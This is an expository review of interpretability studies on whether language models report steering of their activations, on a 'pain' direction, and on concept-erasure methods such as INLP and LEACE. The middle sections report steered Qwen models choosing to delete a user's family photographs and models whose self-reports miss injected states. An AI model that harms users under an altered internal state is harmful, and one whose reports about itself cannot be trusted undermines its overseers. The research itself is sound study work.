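The impact-matched control is a random direction scaled to disturb the output as much as the real one. Controls are usually matched by length instead, but a random direction of equal length usually disturbs the output less, which makes the real alteration look more distinctive than it is. Ferrara measured disturbance by how far the next-token probabilities moved, with 0 meaning no change. Of the eight models, only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a properly matched control, which scored 0.231 against 0.234 for the real alteration. The control in Mistral-7B-Instruct was about 40% too strong (0.080 against 0.057), and the other six models had fixed-length controls that he had not matched for impact.

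The other two controls also tested less than their names suggest. In most runs, the question came before the model had written an answer, so the text-only copy saw only the benchmark prompt. Ferrara directly compared leaving the alteration on with lifting it, using 12 pairs of runs per condition for Qwen and 10 for Mistral. A larger set of tests on three models also showed no detection after the alteration was lifted. None of his tests placed a real delay between the alteration and the question.

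### The null result

The main result, from 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct at several strengths of alteration, was an AUROC of about 0.5007. By the formula above, the models reported a change about 14 more times in 10,000 altered runs than in 10,000 sham runs. An equivalence test places the AUROC within 0.15 percentage points of chance.

The bound covers only pairs in which Ferrara's software could score both answers. Models gave unscorable answers more often after an alteration, so dropping those pairs could bias the comparison. When Ferrara instead counted unscorable answers as no evidence of a change, d′ fell from 0.004 to −0.122. He treats neither figure as evidence about detection. The lower figure mainly reflects failures to answer in the required format, and neither figure suggests that the models could tell the runs apart.

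The bound may be tight partly because the answers hardly varied. In a smaller set of tests with all eight models, every scorable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, whether or not the run was altered. In 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs, Mistral's answer was that something had changed. The large number of runs allows a precise estimate of how little the answers changed, but it doesn't show that a larger or different alteration would have changed them.

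There is much less evidence on the other six models. Each of the eight models was tested on only two items from each of 12 benchmarks, and together they produced 508 usable pairs, 10 of them from the smallest model. Estimates from samples this small can mislead. For example, Mistral's d′ was 0.37 over its 74 pairs in this set but 0.02 over 3,646 pairs in the larger set.

Ferrara also ran 19,520 measurements on three of the models, altering the residual stream, attention heads and other internal features at layers 8 to 31. The overall d′ was 0.022, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.046. When asked which layer had changed, the models declined to answer in 967 of 1,184 trials, so that question measured their willingness to guess more than their ability to locate the change.

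### What the trained reporter can validate

Ferrara supports the null result with two checks. One is a trained reporter, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that he fine-tuned on 400 altered examples, each with a different random direction, and 400 sham examples. He tested it on 100 directions not used in training. It reported all 100 alterations and reported none in the 100 sham runs. The resulting d′ of 5.15 is the highest the scoring allows with that many runs.

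This shows that the procedure can register a correct report, but fine-tuning may have created a connection between layer 16 and the answer that the original model lacks. That possibility doesn't affect Ferrara's claim that ordinary models don't report such changes. But anyone using self-report as a manipulation check can't take the trained copy's success as a reason to treat the original model's "no" as evidence that a manipulation failed.

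The trained reporter was also a very strong control, and Ferrara tested it with a different alteration. He replaced the activations at the first three tokens with a random direction, whereas in the runs at varying strengths he multiplied the existing activations by a factor. He could fix this by testing the trained reporter with the same alterations at the same strengths, including the weakest.

As a second check, Ferrara trained a probe for each model to distinguish altered from unaltered activations. The probes were 95.8% accurate in Qwen and 75.0% accurate in Mistral, and neither was matched by any of its 200 retrained versions with shuffled labels. The alterations therefore left a readable trace in both models, which is the evidence that the manipulation worked. This makes an insensitive report a better explanation of the null result in these two models than a failed manipulation.

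Ferrara concludes that the failure lies between the internal state and the verbal report, because probes can still read the trace in later layers. But he averaged the activations over the whole prompt before giving them to the probes, so the trace could be present at earlier tokens and never reach the token where the model begins its answer. A probe at that token would show whether the trace is missing there or present but unused.

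Ferrara trained no probes on the other six models, so their alterations may have been too weak to report. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 4 of 88 sham runs, 6 of 90 altered runs, and 38% of runs with a random direction, so its answer to the question clearly could change when something inside it changed. Ferrara thinks the reports respond to disturbance in general, although a push towards "yes" would produce the same result. He hadn't matched the random direction's impact to the alteration's in this model, so the random direction may have disturbed the model more.

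### A control without fine-tuning

A better positive control would be an alteration that the original model is known to report. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found such alterations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of Ferrara's eight models. They showed the model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the altered token or "none". In trials with an injection, the model chose the right label 44.3% of the time, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens. Guessing among the ten labels would give 10%.

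The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the labels. Without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" in 97% of trials when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% when they were digits in random order. An experimenter who changed the labels after running the sham trials would not know the new false-alarm rate.

Zou and colleagues used separate data to choose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best, so their results describe favourable conditions, which a positive control needs. When they replaced the concepts with random directions of the same length, the model located them less often than chance. Lindsey likewise found that random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected them, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

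Many of Ferrara's alterations, such as scaling the activations, don't correspond to a concept, so they may be harder to report than a direction for an emotion. He also made none before layer 8, and Hahami and colleagues found that Llama could locate injections only in the first few layers. His null result is good evidence that the yes-or-no question failed to detect the alterations he made in Qwen and Mistral, but much weaker evidence about whether it would detect a concept injected early in the network.

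### Confidence changes when the answer doesn't

Ferrara's null result had one exception. Qwen always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 after an alteration. Confidence distinguished the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

Ferrara chose this result as the largest of eight estimates, one for each model, and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Unlike the main result, it hardly changed when he scored the missing answers differently. The interval is also well above 0.50, so the finding is credible for this model, though it needs to be replicated on new items.

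However, this result comes only from comparing altered runs with sham runs, and almost any disturbance might make a model less confident. Comparing the altered runs with runs that use the impact-matched random direction would show whether confidence depends on the particular alteration. If it doesn't, confidence could still show whether the activations changed, but not whether the model became sad.

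### Why models answer "no"

Several studies from 2026 suggest that models answer "no" by default, and that evidence of an injection has to overcome this default. In the Qwen model studied by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a strong signal for "yes" appeared in the intermediate layers and largely disappeared in the last few. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in their two larger models. When these models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, and it fell in the late layers. On factual questions, injection lowered the ratio, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the signal.

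Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the source of the default in Gemma3-27B. They broke the model's computation into features, components that each respond to a particular pattern. Some features in the layers soon after the injection respond to the disturbance, and which ones respond depends on the injected concept. These features suppress the same set of later "gate" features, which otherwise promote the answer "No". When the early features respond too weakly, the gates stay active and the model denies the injection.

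To find these features, the researchers replaced parts of the model with a trained approximation, which may not match the original computation exactly. Zou and colleagues studied the model's own attention heads instead. They found "gate heads" that affect whether the model reports a position at all, and "router heads" in a later layer that help choose which position it reports. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models tended to answer "none", even if the router heads still carried the position. The two studies used different tasks and describe different components, so they support the idea of a default "no" more than any particular circuit.

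The default seems to come from the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell to almost zero only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This was also the first stage at which the model showed any real ability to tell injected runs from uninjected ones. Training a model to say "no" more often therefore doesn't necessarily make its answers less informative, because a "yes" is weak evidence of an injection if the model often says it without one.

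Macar and colleagues then removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts much as they learn to refuse. The table shows the effect on detection. The last two columns assume that an injection and no injection were equally likely beforehand.

| Version of Gemma3-27B | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Probability of an injection after "yes" | Probability of no injection after "no" |
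|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 41% | 42.3% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0.0% | close to 1 | 0.53 |
| Assistant, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

At this injection strength, a "no" from the ordinary assistant is almost useless as evidence that nothing was injected. Removing the refusal direction makes a "no" more informative but causes some false alarms. With that direction removed, the same network could also report many of the injections that the assistant had denied.

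The required answer format can also strengthen the default. Requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" answer suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B, but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara required his models, the largest of which had about 15 billion parameters, to answer in JSON, a fixed data format. That requirement could explain part of his null result. He could test this by letting the same models answer in free text.

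Macar and colleagues found a smaller change that worked even better than removing the refusal direction. Adding a single trained vector to the model's computation raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without a meaningful increase in false alarms. A single vector is unlikely to have created a whole detection mechanism, so the model was probably already computing most of what it needed for the report. The model with the added vector is therefore a more informative positive control than an extensively fine-tuned copy. But the original model still misses most injections, so an experimenter who questions it can't assume it is as sensitive as the altered one.

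## One injected state examined with many checks

Researchers usually check a manipulation in one or two ways, but they have run many more checks on a direction that is supposed to represent pain. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted this direction from 25 open-weight models and found that adding it makes some of them choose harmful actions. Ferrara then used the direction in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* to test whether models can report the state it produces. That study also included his experiment with sadness in Qwen2.5-32B.

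Both papers are preprints from autumn 2026. Ferrara tested reporting only in Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models. Larger models may answer differently, since Lindsey found that some Claude models can occasionally name an injected concept.

### A direction for pain

Tagliabue and colleagues use "pain" broadly, to include physical pain, grief, humiliation, repeated failure and having to act against one's values. They wrote 200 first-person sentences, each followed by the words "I feel:". Half describe a painful situation. Most of the others describe something that shares one feature with pain but leaves out the pain itself, such as a threat that hasn't caused harm yet, a bad turn of events, or the weight of a blanket on the skin.

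The researchers recorded the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for the control sentences from the average for the painful ones to get a direction. They removed the components that account for half of the variation among the controls, so that the direction wouldn't just pick up whatever varies most in ordinary text. On held-out sentences, a random painful sentence scored higher along this direction than a random control 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

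Sentences about injuries that don't hurt scored below the painful ones but above the other controls, so the direction partly tracks injury. The direction also overlaps with other bad feelings more than the first comparison suggested. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The similarity between pain and fear was only 0.12, but the controls included sentences about fear, so subtracting them had removed much of what the two share. When the researchers subtracted neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. The similarity between pain and negative emotion in general rose from 0.21 to 0.77.

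Steering with the direction had a similar effect in all 25 models when they completed neutral prompts, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer. As the dose increased, the completions went from vague discomfort to statements of worthlessness and failure, and finally to repetition or nonsense. They almost never mentioned the body.

### The button task and its controls

To test whether the state affects behaviour, Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters a choice between two buttons. They first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have feelings, because the two larger ones rarely used the buttons otherwise. In one version, the first button was said to relieve the model's pain but delete photographs of the user's children, and the other did nothing. The 32-billion-parameter model chose deletion 55% of the time when steered, 15%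 of the time with random directions of the same length, and never without steering.

One check tested whether the models were pressing the relief button to escape from pain, as they seemed to be. The button turned the steering off in some runs and had no effect in others. The larger models pressed it again much less often when it had worked, as would be expected if it had relieved pain. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was almost as large when the steering used a random direction (52 percentage points, against 58 for pain), so the check shows only that repeated pressing depends on whether steering is on.

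The promise of relief was also unnecessary, since 75% of the time the steered model chose a button that only deleted the photographs. When relief had no downside, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered model did (56% against 86%).

Some of the other tests for relief-seeking could easily have missed it. In one, the model had two unlabelled buttons, one that removed the pain direction and another that removed a random direction. The only feedback was the word "Done", and pressing a button left the earlier tokens steered, so the model may have had no way to detect the relief. In another, Qwen and Llama never called an undescribed reset tool in about 2,800 steered turns. Their training to deny having feelings could explain this just as well as a lack of relief-seeking.

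The effect on choices appears only in a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the usual strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model. At one and a half times the usual strength, choices depended on the order of the buttons. The model deleted the photographs in 40% of runs when the delete button came first and in 71% when it came second. An experimenter who had tried only half the usual strength would probably have concluded that the direction doesn't affect choices.

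### What the steered models wrote

Ferrara first had Llama complete ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:" while steering it at several doses. Without steering, none of the completions contained self-critical words such as "guilty" or "worthless". The pain direction produced such words in 3 of 10 completions at a dose of 0.3, 9 at the working dose of 0.6, and all 10 at 0.9. The sadness direction produced them in 6 of 10 at 0.9, while fear and a random direction never produced them in more than one.

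None of the 160 completions, under any direction or dose, contained a word for physical pain, such as "hurt" or "ache". An experimenter who counted only those words would have concluded that the manipulation had failed.

The self-critical words are much like those that Tagliabue and colleagues had already seen in steered text. The check therefore confirms that Ferrara's steering reproduced their effect, but not that the effect is pain. The count is also crude, because 5 of the 9 matches at the working dose were in lists that the model had written itself, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy".

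### Whether the models named the state

In the main experiment, each model read and answered 120 ordinary tasks while Ferrara steered it. He then asked about its state in a new turn. He tested Llama and the two Qwen models, and also tested each Qwen model with an adapter, a small set of added weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the denials of feeling. He asked for each report twice, once with the steering reapplied to the earlier text and once, as a text-only control, from the same transcript without steering.

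The activations added almost nothing to what the text revealed. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were tested in 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and dose, with 120 tasks in each. In 106 combinations, there was no task on which the model named the injected emotion with the steering but not from the text alone, so the true rate of such cases in each is probably below 2.5%. The other two combinations had one such task each. Llama named injected pain under only one combination of wording and dose, on 4 of 120 tasks, and it also named pain on 3 of those 4 from the text alone.

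Steering with an emotion also rarely made the models more likely to report a change than the text alone did. The one clear exception was Llama at the highest dose, when the question mentioned injected patterns. It reported a change on 8 tasks where it had reported none with the text alone, a difference of 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.2), but it didn't call the change pain. With so many comparisons, one such difference could be due to chance.

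Trained denial doesn't explain the result either. With the adapter, Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering "nothing" to the question about injected patterns and chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. It did so just as often in sham runs, so the adapter mainly replaced one default answer with another. In contrast, Macar and colleagues made Gemma's answers more informative by removing its refusal direction.

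### Changing the question

Ferrara also tried questions that should be more sensitive than a single choice with "nothing" among the options. He recorded the probabilities of eleven lettered answers, made the models choose between two emotions, let them describe their state freely, and had them complete the sentence "Right now I feel". He also tested six more directions: joy, anger, calm, ocean, bread and music. No model named pain significantly more often with any of these methods than it did from the text alone.

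The new directions partly serve as positive controls, because they had the same length as the pain direction and Ferrara added them at the same layer. For each task, he checked which of the eleven answers gained the most probability from the steering. By chance, this would be the correct answer on about 9% of tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, with or without the adapter, the correct answer for joy, calm, ocean or music gained the most on 15% to 55% of tasks at the highest dose in the conditions where the effect was clear. The correct answer for pain showed no such advantage over the other emotions and topics. Since this measure can detect some injected content in Qwen, its null result for pain is informative.

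The same measure found nothing specific in Llama for any direction. Ferrara also tried twice to train Llama to report the injected states by letter, but both attempts failed, with accuracy on sham runs of 5% and 12.5%. Llama did learn to report the states in words. The lettered questions therefore have no working positive control in Llama, and their null result for pain could be due to the format.

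### Steered text and an unsteered reader

In the text-only control, models that saw only the text of pain-steered answers at the highest dose named pain as their own state in 5 of 1,800 reports. This low rate can give the impression that the steered answers contained hardly any sign of emotion.

Ferrara then showed the steered answers to an unsteered copy of the model, presented them as passages by another person, and asked about their emotional tone. The unsteered copy labelled 15% to 79% of the pain-steered answers as pain, depending on the model. The emotion was often easy to recognize in the text, although the question about the model's own state had not detected it.

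The text-only control still shows whether the activations add anything to a self-report, but it doesn't measure how much the text reveals. An experimenter who only wants to know whether the steering worked would do better to show the text to an unsteered reader than to ask the steered model about itself.

### Asking while the steering stays on

In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments with Llama 3B, ratings changed mainly when steering continued through the question. Ferrara therefore repeated his test with steering on throughout the question and the answer.

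At the working dose, the models still rarely named pain. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter ever did, in 1.9% of reports. Llama reported no change 93.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 78.1% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B every time.

At a dose of 1.5, the models often stopped answering the question and wrote in the voice of the injected emotion. Between 65% and 100% of the reports contained no usable answer, so Ferrara had another model classify them without being told the condition. As a control, he asked the same steered models about the tone of a neutral passage, which he presented as someone else's writing. The table shows the results for the pain direction at this dose.

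| Model | Names pain in itself | Names pain in a neutral passage | Unsteered reader labels the steered text as pain | Unsteered reader labels the steered text as sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 53.3% |

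Llama was about as likely to find pain in a neutral passage as to report it in itself, so the steering probably affected any judgement about emotion. Without the neutral passage, Llama's 37.8% would have looked like successful self-report. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.8 to 9.7 percentage points, so the comparison could have missed a modest ability to report. The results at the working dose are more informative because most models still answered the question.

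The same procedure did detect other emotions. When steered toward fear at the highest dose, Qwen2.5-7B named fear in itself in 37.2% of trials and in the neutral passage in 7.5%. In six of 20 tests of sadness and fear, the models named the injected emotion significantly more often in themselves than in the passage, and in two they named it significantly less often. For pain, the only significant excess was the 2.2-point excess in Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter.

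### Reading the state where the answer forms

In his earlier study, Ferrara averaged activations over the whole prompt, so his probe couldn't show whether the information reached the token where the answer begins. For the pain direction, he trained probes on the last token before the report. He never steered that token in the main experiment, so any trace there had to come from earlier tokens through the model's attention.

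The probes distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the model had only the altered text. In Llama, the trace appeared at the first layer that could attend to the steered activations and was still there at the last layer, where a probe distinguished seven conditions with 99.5% accuracy. The corresponding accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was 84%.

This is strong evidence that the manipulation left a trace where the answer forms. It doesn't show that the trace represents pain, because Ferrara trained the probes to identify which vector he had added, and they could identify random vectors too. It also doesn't show that the model uses the trace in its answer.

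Ferrara also added the pain direction at the last token before the answer, at seven layers. Pain became the most probable answer in at most 5 of 60 trials in Llama and 1 of 60 in Qwen. Guessing among the eleven options would give about 5. Adding the direction evidently doesn't just make the models say "pain". But Ferrara had no trained reporter for this version, so the test doesn't show that a model could have reported such a brief injection.

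Changing the layer of the original injection didn't help with pain either. When Llama and Qwen had only two labels to choose from, early-layer injections made them more likely to choose the correct one for sadness, joy and ocean, but not for pain. So the early-layer advantage that Hahami and colleagues found for locating injections doesn't extend to naming pain.

### A closer positive control

In his earlier study, Ferrara trained the reporter on random directions, which were a poor match for the alterations he was testing. He trained the new reporters on the pain, sadness, fear and random directions from the main experiment. The visible text was the same in every condition, so a reporter could succeed only by using its activations.

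Ferrara trained the reporters on 80 tasks for four of the five model versions, leaving out Qwen2.5-32B with the adapter. They gave the correct answer on all 40 held-out tasks with the wording used in training. On the same transcripts, the models without reporter training never named pain, sadness or fear. The reporting procedure can therefore convey the correct answer at doses of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.5. Ferrara didn't evaluate the reporters at 0.3, the lowest dose in the main experiment, so they can't validate the null result at that dose.

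The reporters did not learn a general ability to describe their states. Ferrara trained new reporters on six directions and tested them on five others. Llama named none of the new states correctly with the wording used in training, and Qwen named them correctly in 0% to 6% of trials. Qwen reported sadness as pain every time, because pain was the closest state it had learned. If such a reporter were used as a manipulation check for an emotion it had not been trained on, it would sometimes give a consistent but wrong answer.

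### Effects on choices

Ferrara repeated the button task, including the comparison in which one button deletes the user's photographs, the other turns on a desk lamp, and neither offers relief. Each percentage in the table is the share of choices that deleted the photographs.

| Model | No steering | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7% | 44.3% | 19.8% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
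| Qwen2.5-7B with adapter | 1.7% | 29.5% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 80.2% | 29.2% | 3.2% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with adapter | 0.0% | 83.4% | 15.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |

Tagliabue and colleagues had found 83% for pain and 10% for sadness in the last of these models, so the result replicates well. It also probably doesn't depend on having picked an unusual random direction, because they ran 100 random directions on four similar comparisons and no more than 5 matched pain in any comparison.

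Whether the effect looks specific to pain depends on what the other button does. When that button was connected to nothing, Qwen2.5-32B without the adapter deleted the photographs in 56.2% of runs under pain and 55.9% under sadness. Someone who tested only that button could have concluded that any sad or painful state has the same effect.

The order of the buttons mattered too. In one version, the harmful button promised relief and the alternative did nothing. The pain direction made Qwen2.5-32B delete the user's files in 67.3% of runs when the harmful button came first and 9.4% when it came second. Ferrara used both orders equally often, so order doesn't bias the overall rates, but much of the effect in this version was a shift towards choosing the first button.

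Ferrara also asked the models for reports after they had chosen. Under pain steering, Qwen2.5-32B never named pain or any other change in 1,212 reports, 373 of which followed a harmful choice. After a harmful choice, Qwen2.5-7B named pain in 15.2% of reports from the text alone, but in 5.8% when Ferrara reapplied the pain direction. An experimenter relying on self-report might therefore have concluded that the direction reduces pain.

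### What the steering changed

The changes in the text, the probe results and the choices all show that the manipulation worked, but self-report did not detect it. When Ferrara asked whether anything had altered a model's activations, "nothing changed" was the wrong answer. Failing to name pain is an error only if the injected state was pain, and researchers disagree about whether it was.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the evidence for a pain direction could come from word associations. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it. He averaged the word vectors in each of Tagliabue and colleagues' sentences and built a pain direction from these averages by the same subtraction. This method ignores word order and involves no language model.

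With word vectors, a held-out painful sentence outscored a control 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. Counting keywords had reached at most 73%. The overlap with fear also depended on the choice of control sentences in the same way as it did in the language models. A direction can therefore separate painful sentences from controls quite well without representing anyone's pain.

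The word vectors didn't match the models on everything. They separated pain from intense positive experiences only 66% to 71% of the time, while the models' directions separated the two every time. Barenholtz treats his results as the minimum that word associations can explain. The results don't show that the models lack a representation of pain, and they can't account for the effects of steering, because averaged word vectors don't produce behaviour.

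In a revised version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues looked for properties that word associations wouldn't reproduce. They scored 420 conversations in which a user mistreated the model, described their own suffering or did neither. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the user's suffering. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

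They also changed the target of the insult while keeping the words nearly constant. For example, they turned "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot", so that the user was insulting themselves. The pain score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the type of insult. This is good evidence that the score doesn't depend only on which words appear.

It is less clear whose pain the direction tracks. The pattern barely changed when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant was abusive and the user was about to reply. It also held when they told each model it was a nurse or a talking teapot. The direction may represent harm to whoever speaks next, although the models may not have fully adopted these characters.

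### Evidence from each layer

A developer who released a version of Qwen3.5-4B with the pain direction removed had argued that the direction only tracks whether text is about pain, regardless of who is in pain. Ferrara tested this in Llama and the two Qwen models by building one direction from first-person sentences and another from the same sentences in the third person.

The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.73, so most of what they represent is pain in general. But first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain on the first-person direction, relative to matching control sentences. The change of pronoun alone explained little of this difference. The difference appeared at nearly every layer in all three models, and a signal that tracked only the topic of pain would not produce it.

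Ferrara then presented 20 insults and threats in three ways: the user directed them at the assistant, planned to use them on a colleague, or quoted them as a partner's words. At the late layer where he had originally read the direction, they scored lower when aimed at the assistant than in either other case. Tagliabue told him that the original team had made this kind of comparison in the middle layers, so Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer and repeated the test.

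In Qwen2.5-32B, insults aimed at the assistant scored significantly higher than both alternatives at 15 of 64 layers, most of them early. The same was true at 6 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama. At the last layer of every model, insults aimed at other people scored higher. An experimenter who read only one layer could have concluded that the direction favours harm to the model, harm to others, or neither, depending on the layer. The results also depend on 20 sentences and one way of framing each target.

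These findings rule out a pure topic signal, but they don't establish that steering puts the model in pain. In three of the five model versions, unsteered readers described the pain-steered text as sad more often than painful. The choices are also hard to interpret. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked the steered 32-billion-parameter model which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it named the harmful button both times on 52% of the prompts. The steering may therefore draw the model towards descriptions of loss and damage whatever the question, without making it prefer harm. It doesn't seem to damage the model's reasoning in general, since the same model answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly.

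The state that steering produces may also differ from any that arises in ordinary conversation. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model. These conversations raise the pain score without steering, but when offered the button that deletes the photographs, the model didn't press it in any of 560 choices. The activation in these conversations may have been too weak to make the model press the button, or steering may do something that a high pain score alone doesn't.

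Deleting a family's photographs is also an extreme act, so this test could miss a smaller effect on behaviour. Milder options would make it more sensitive. The experimenter could also steer the model only until its pain score matched the score in those conversations. If the conversations and the steering then shifted the milder choices by similar amounts, that would support using the steered state as a model of the natural one.

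## Experiments that remove information

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations. An experimenter can also delete information from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the model then chooses the wrong verb form more often, it was probably using that information. If its choices stay the same, either it didn't use the information or the deletion failed.

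When an experiment deletes information, an insensitive check makes a failed deletion look successful, because a probe that can't find the property gives the same result as a probe reading activations that no longer contain it. This is the opposite of the error in steering experiments, where an insensitive check makes a successful manipulation look like a failure.

### Removing one direction at a time

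*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

Take a toy model with two numbers per token. Its activations average (0, 0) for singular subjects and (2, 1) for plural ones. Suppose a trained classifier projects each activation onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The plural average scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. To delete the direction, the experimenter subtracts the score times the direction:

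(2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. After this step, every activation scores 0, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The activations all lie on a single line, the classifier's null space.

However, the plural average is still (0.8, −0.6) and the singular average is still (0, 0), so a new classifier could separate the groups by their position along the line. INLP would then delete that direction too, leaving nothing in this two-dimensional example. A language model's internal states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and when a property has two values, each round removes only one.

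### What BERT lost

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to study BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed one grammatical property at a time from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties.

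| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (such as subject or object) | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (such as noun or verb) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
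| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The largest drop came from removing the directions for grammatical role, but removing random directions did almost as much damage, so most of that drop was not specific to grammatical role. The removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything in them. For part of speech, the drop was 28 percentage points larger than in the random control.

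The predicted words are further evidence that the removal affected part of speech. With part of speech removed, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" in some sentences with "rotate", "say" and "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, Elazar and colleagues found that the number BERT predicted to be nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it would be unlikely to produce this mistake so often.

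A probe on BERT's last layer could tell whether a word started a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information didn't lower word accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. In a version of the task where the word to predict was hidden, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers, although the loss was small for phrase starts. The null result at the last layer therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores phrase boundaries.

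### Making the averages equal

INLP often removes more directions than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed only the direction between the averages of two groups. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did. In the toy model, that direction runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and removing it moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step.

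*LEACE* (2023) explains why this works by proving that a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the groups' average activations differ. The proof applies to convex losses, the kind researchers normally use to train such classifiers.

LEACE then finds the smallest change, in average squared distance, that makes the group averages equal. It replaces each activation x with

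x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Researchers often remove a concept by subtracting an activation's projection onto the concept's direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that this is the special case of LEACE in which the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

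*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have the same average in two groups and still help tell them apart. Suppose the score takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in one group and is always 0 in the other. Both averages are 0, but the second group has the higher score in two-thirds of pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67 instead of 0.50. Some newer methods therefore try to make the activations statistically independent of the property, which requires more than equal averages. Another newer method, SPLINCE, keeps the averages equal while preserving the correlation between the activations and the task the model has to perform.

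### When the property survives

Linear methods can also miss a property that depends on a nonlinear combination of coordinates. Suppose plural subjects produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while singular subjects produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, and a network's later layers can compute something similar.

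Ravfogel and colleagues found that some gender information remained in word vectors after they used INLP to remove it. They trained classifiers on words with strong masculine or feminine associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the altered vectors still reached 85.0%.

If a model's behaviour doesn't change after such a removal, the model might still be using what was left. The experimenter should therefore train a non-linear probe on the altered activations before interpreting the null result. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses a non-linear probe to guide the removal itself. A flexible probe can learn a task from its training labels even when the activations don't represent the property in a usable form, so the experimenter also needs controls to interpret the probe's success.

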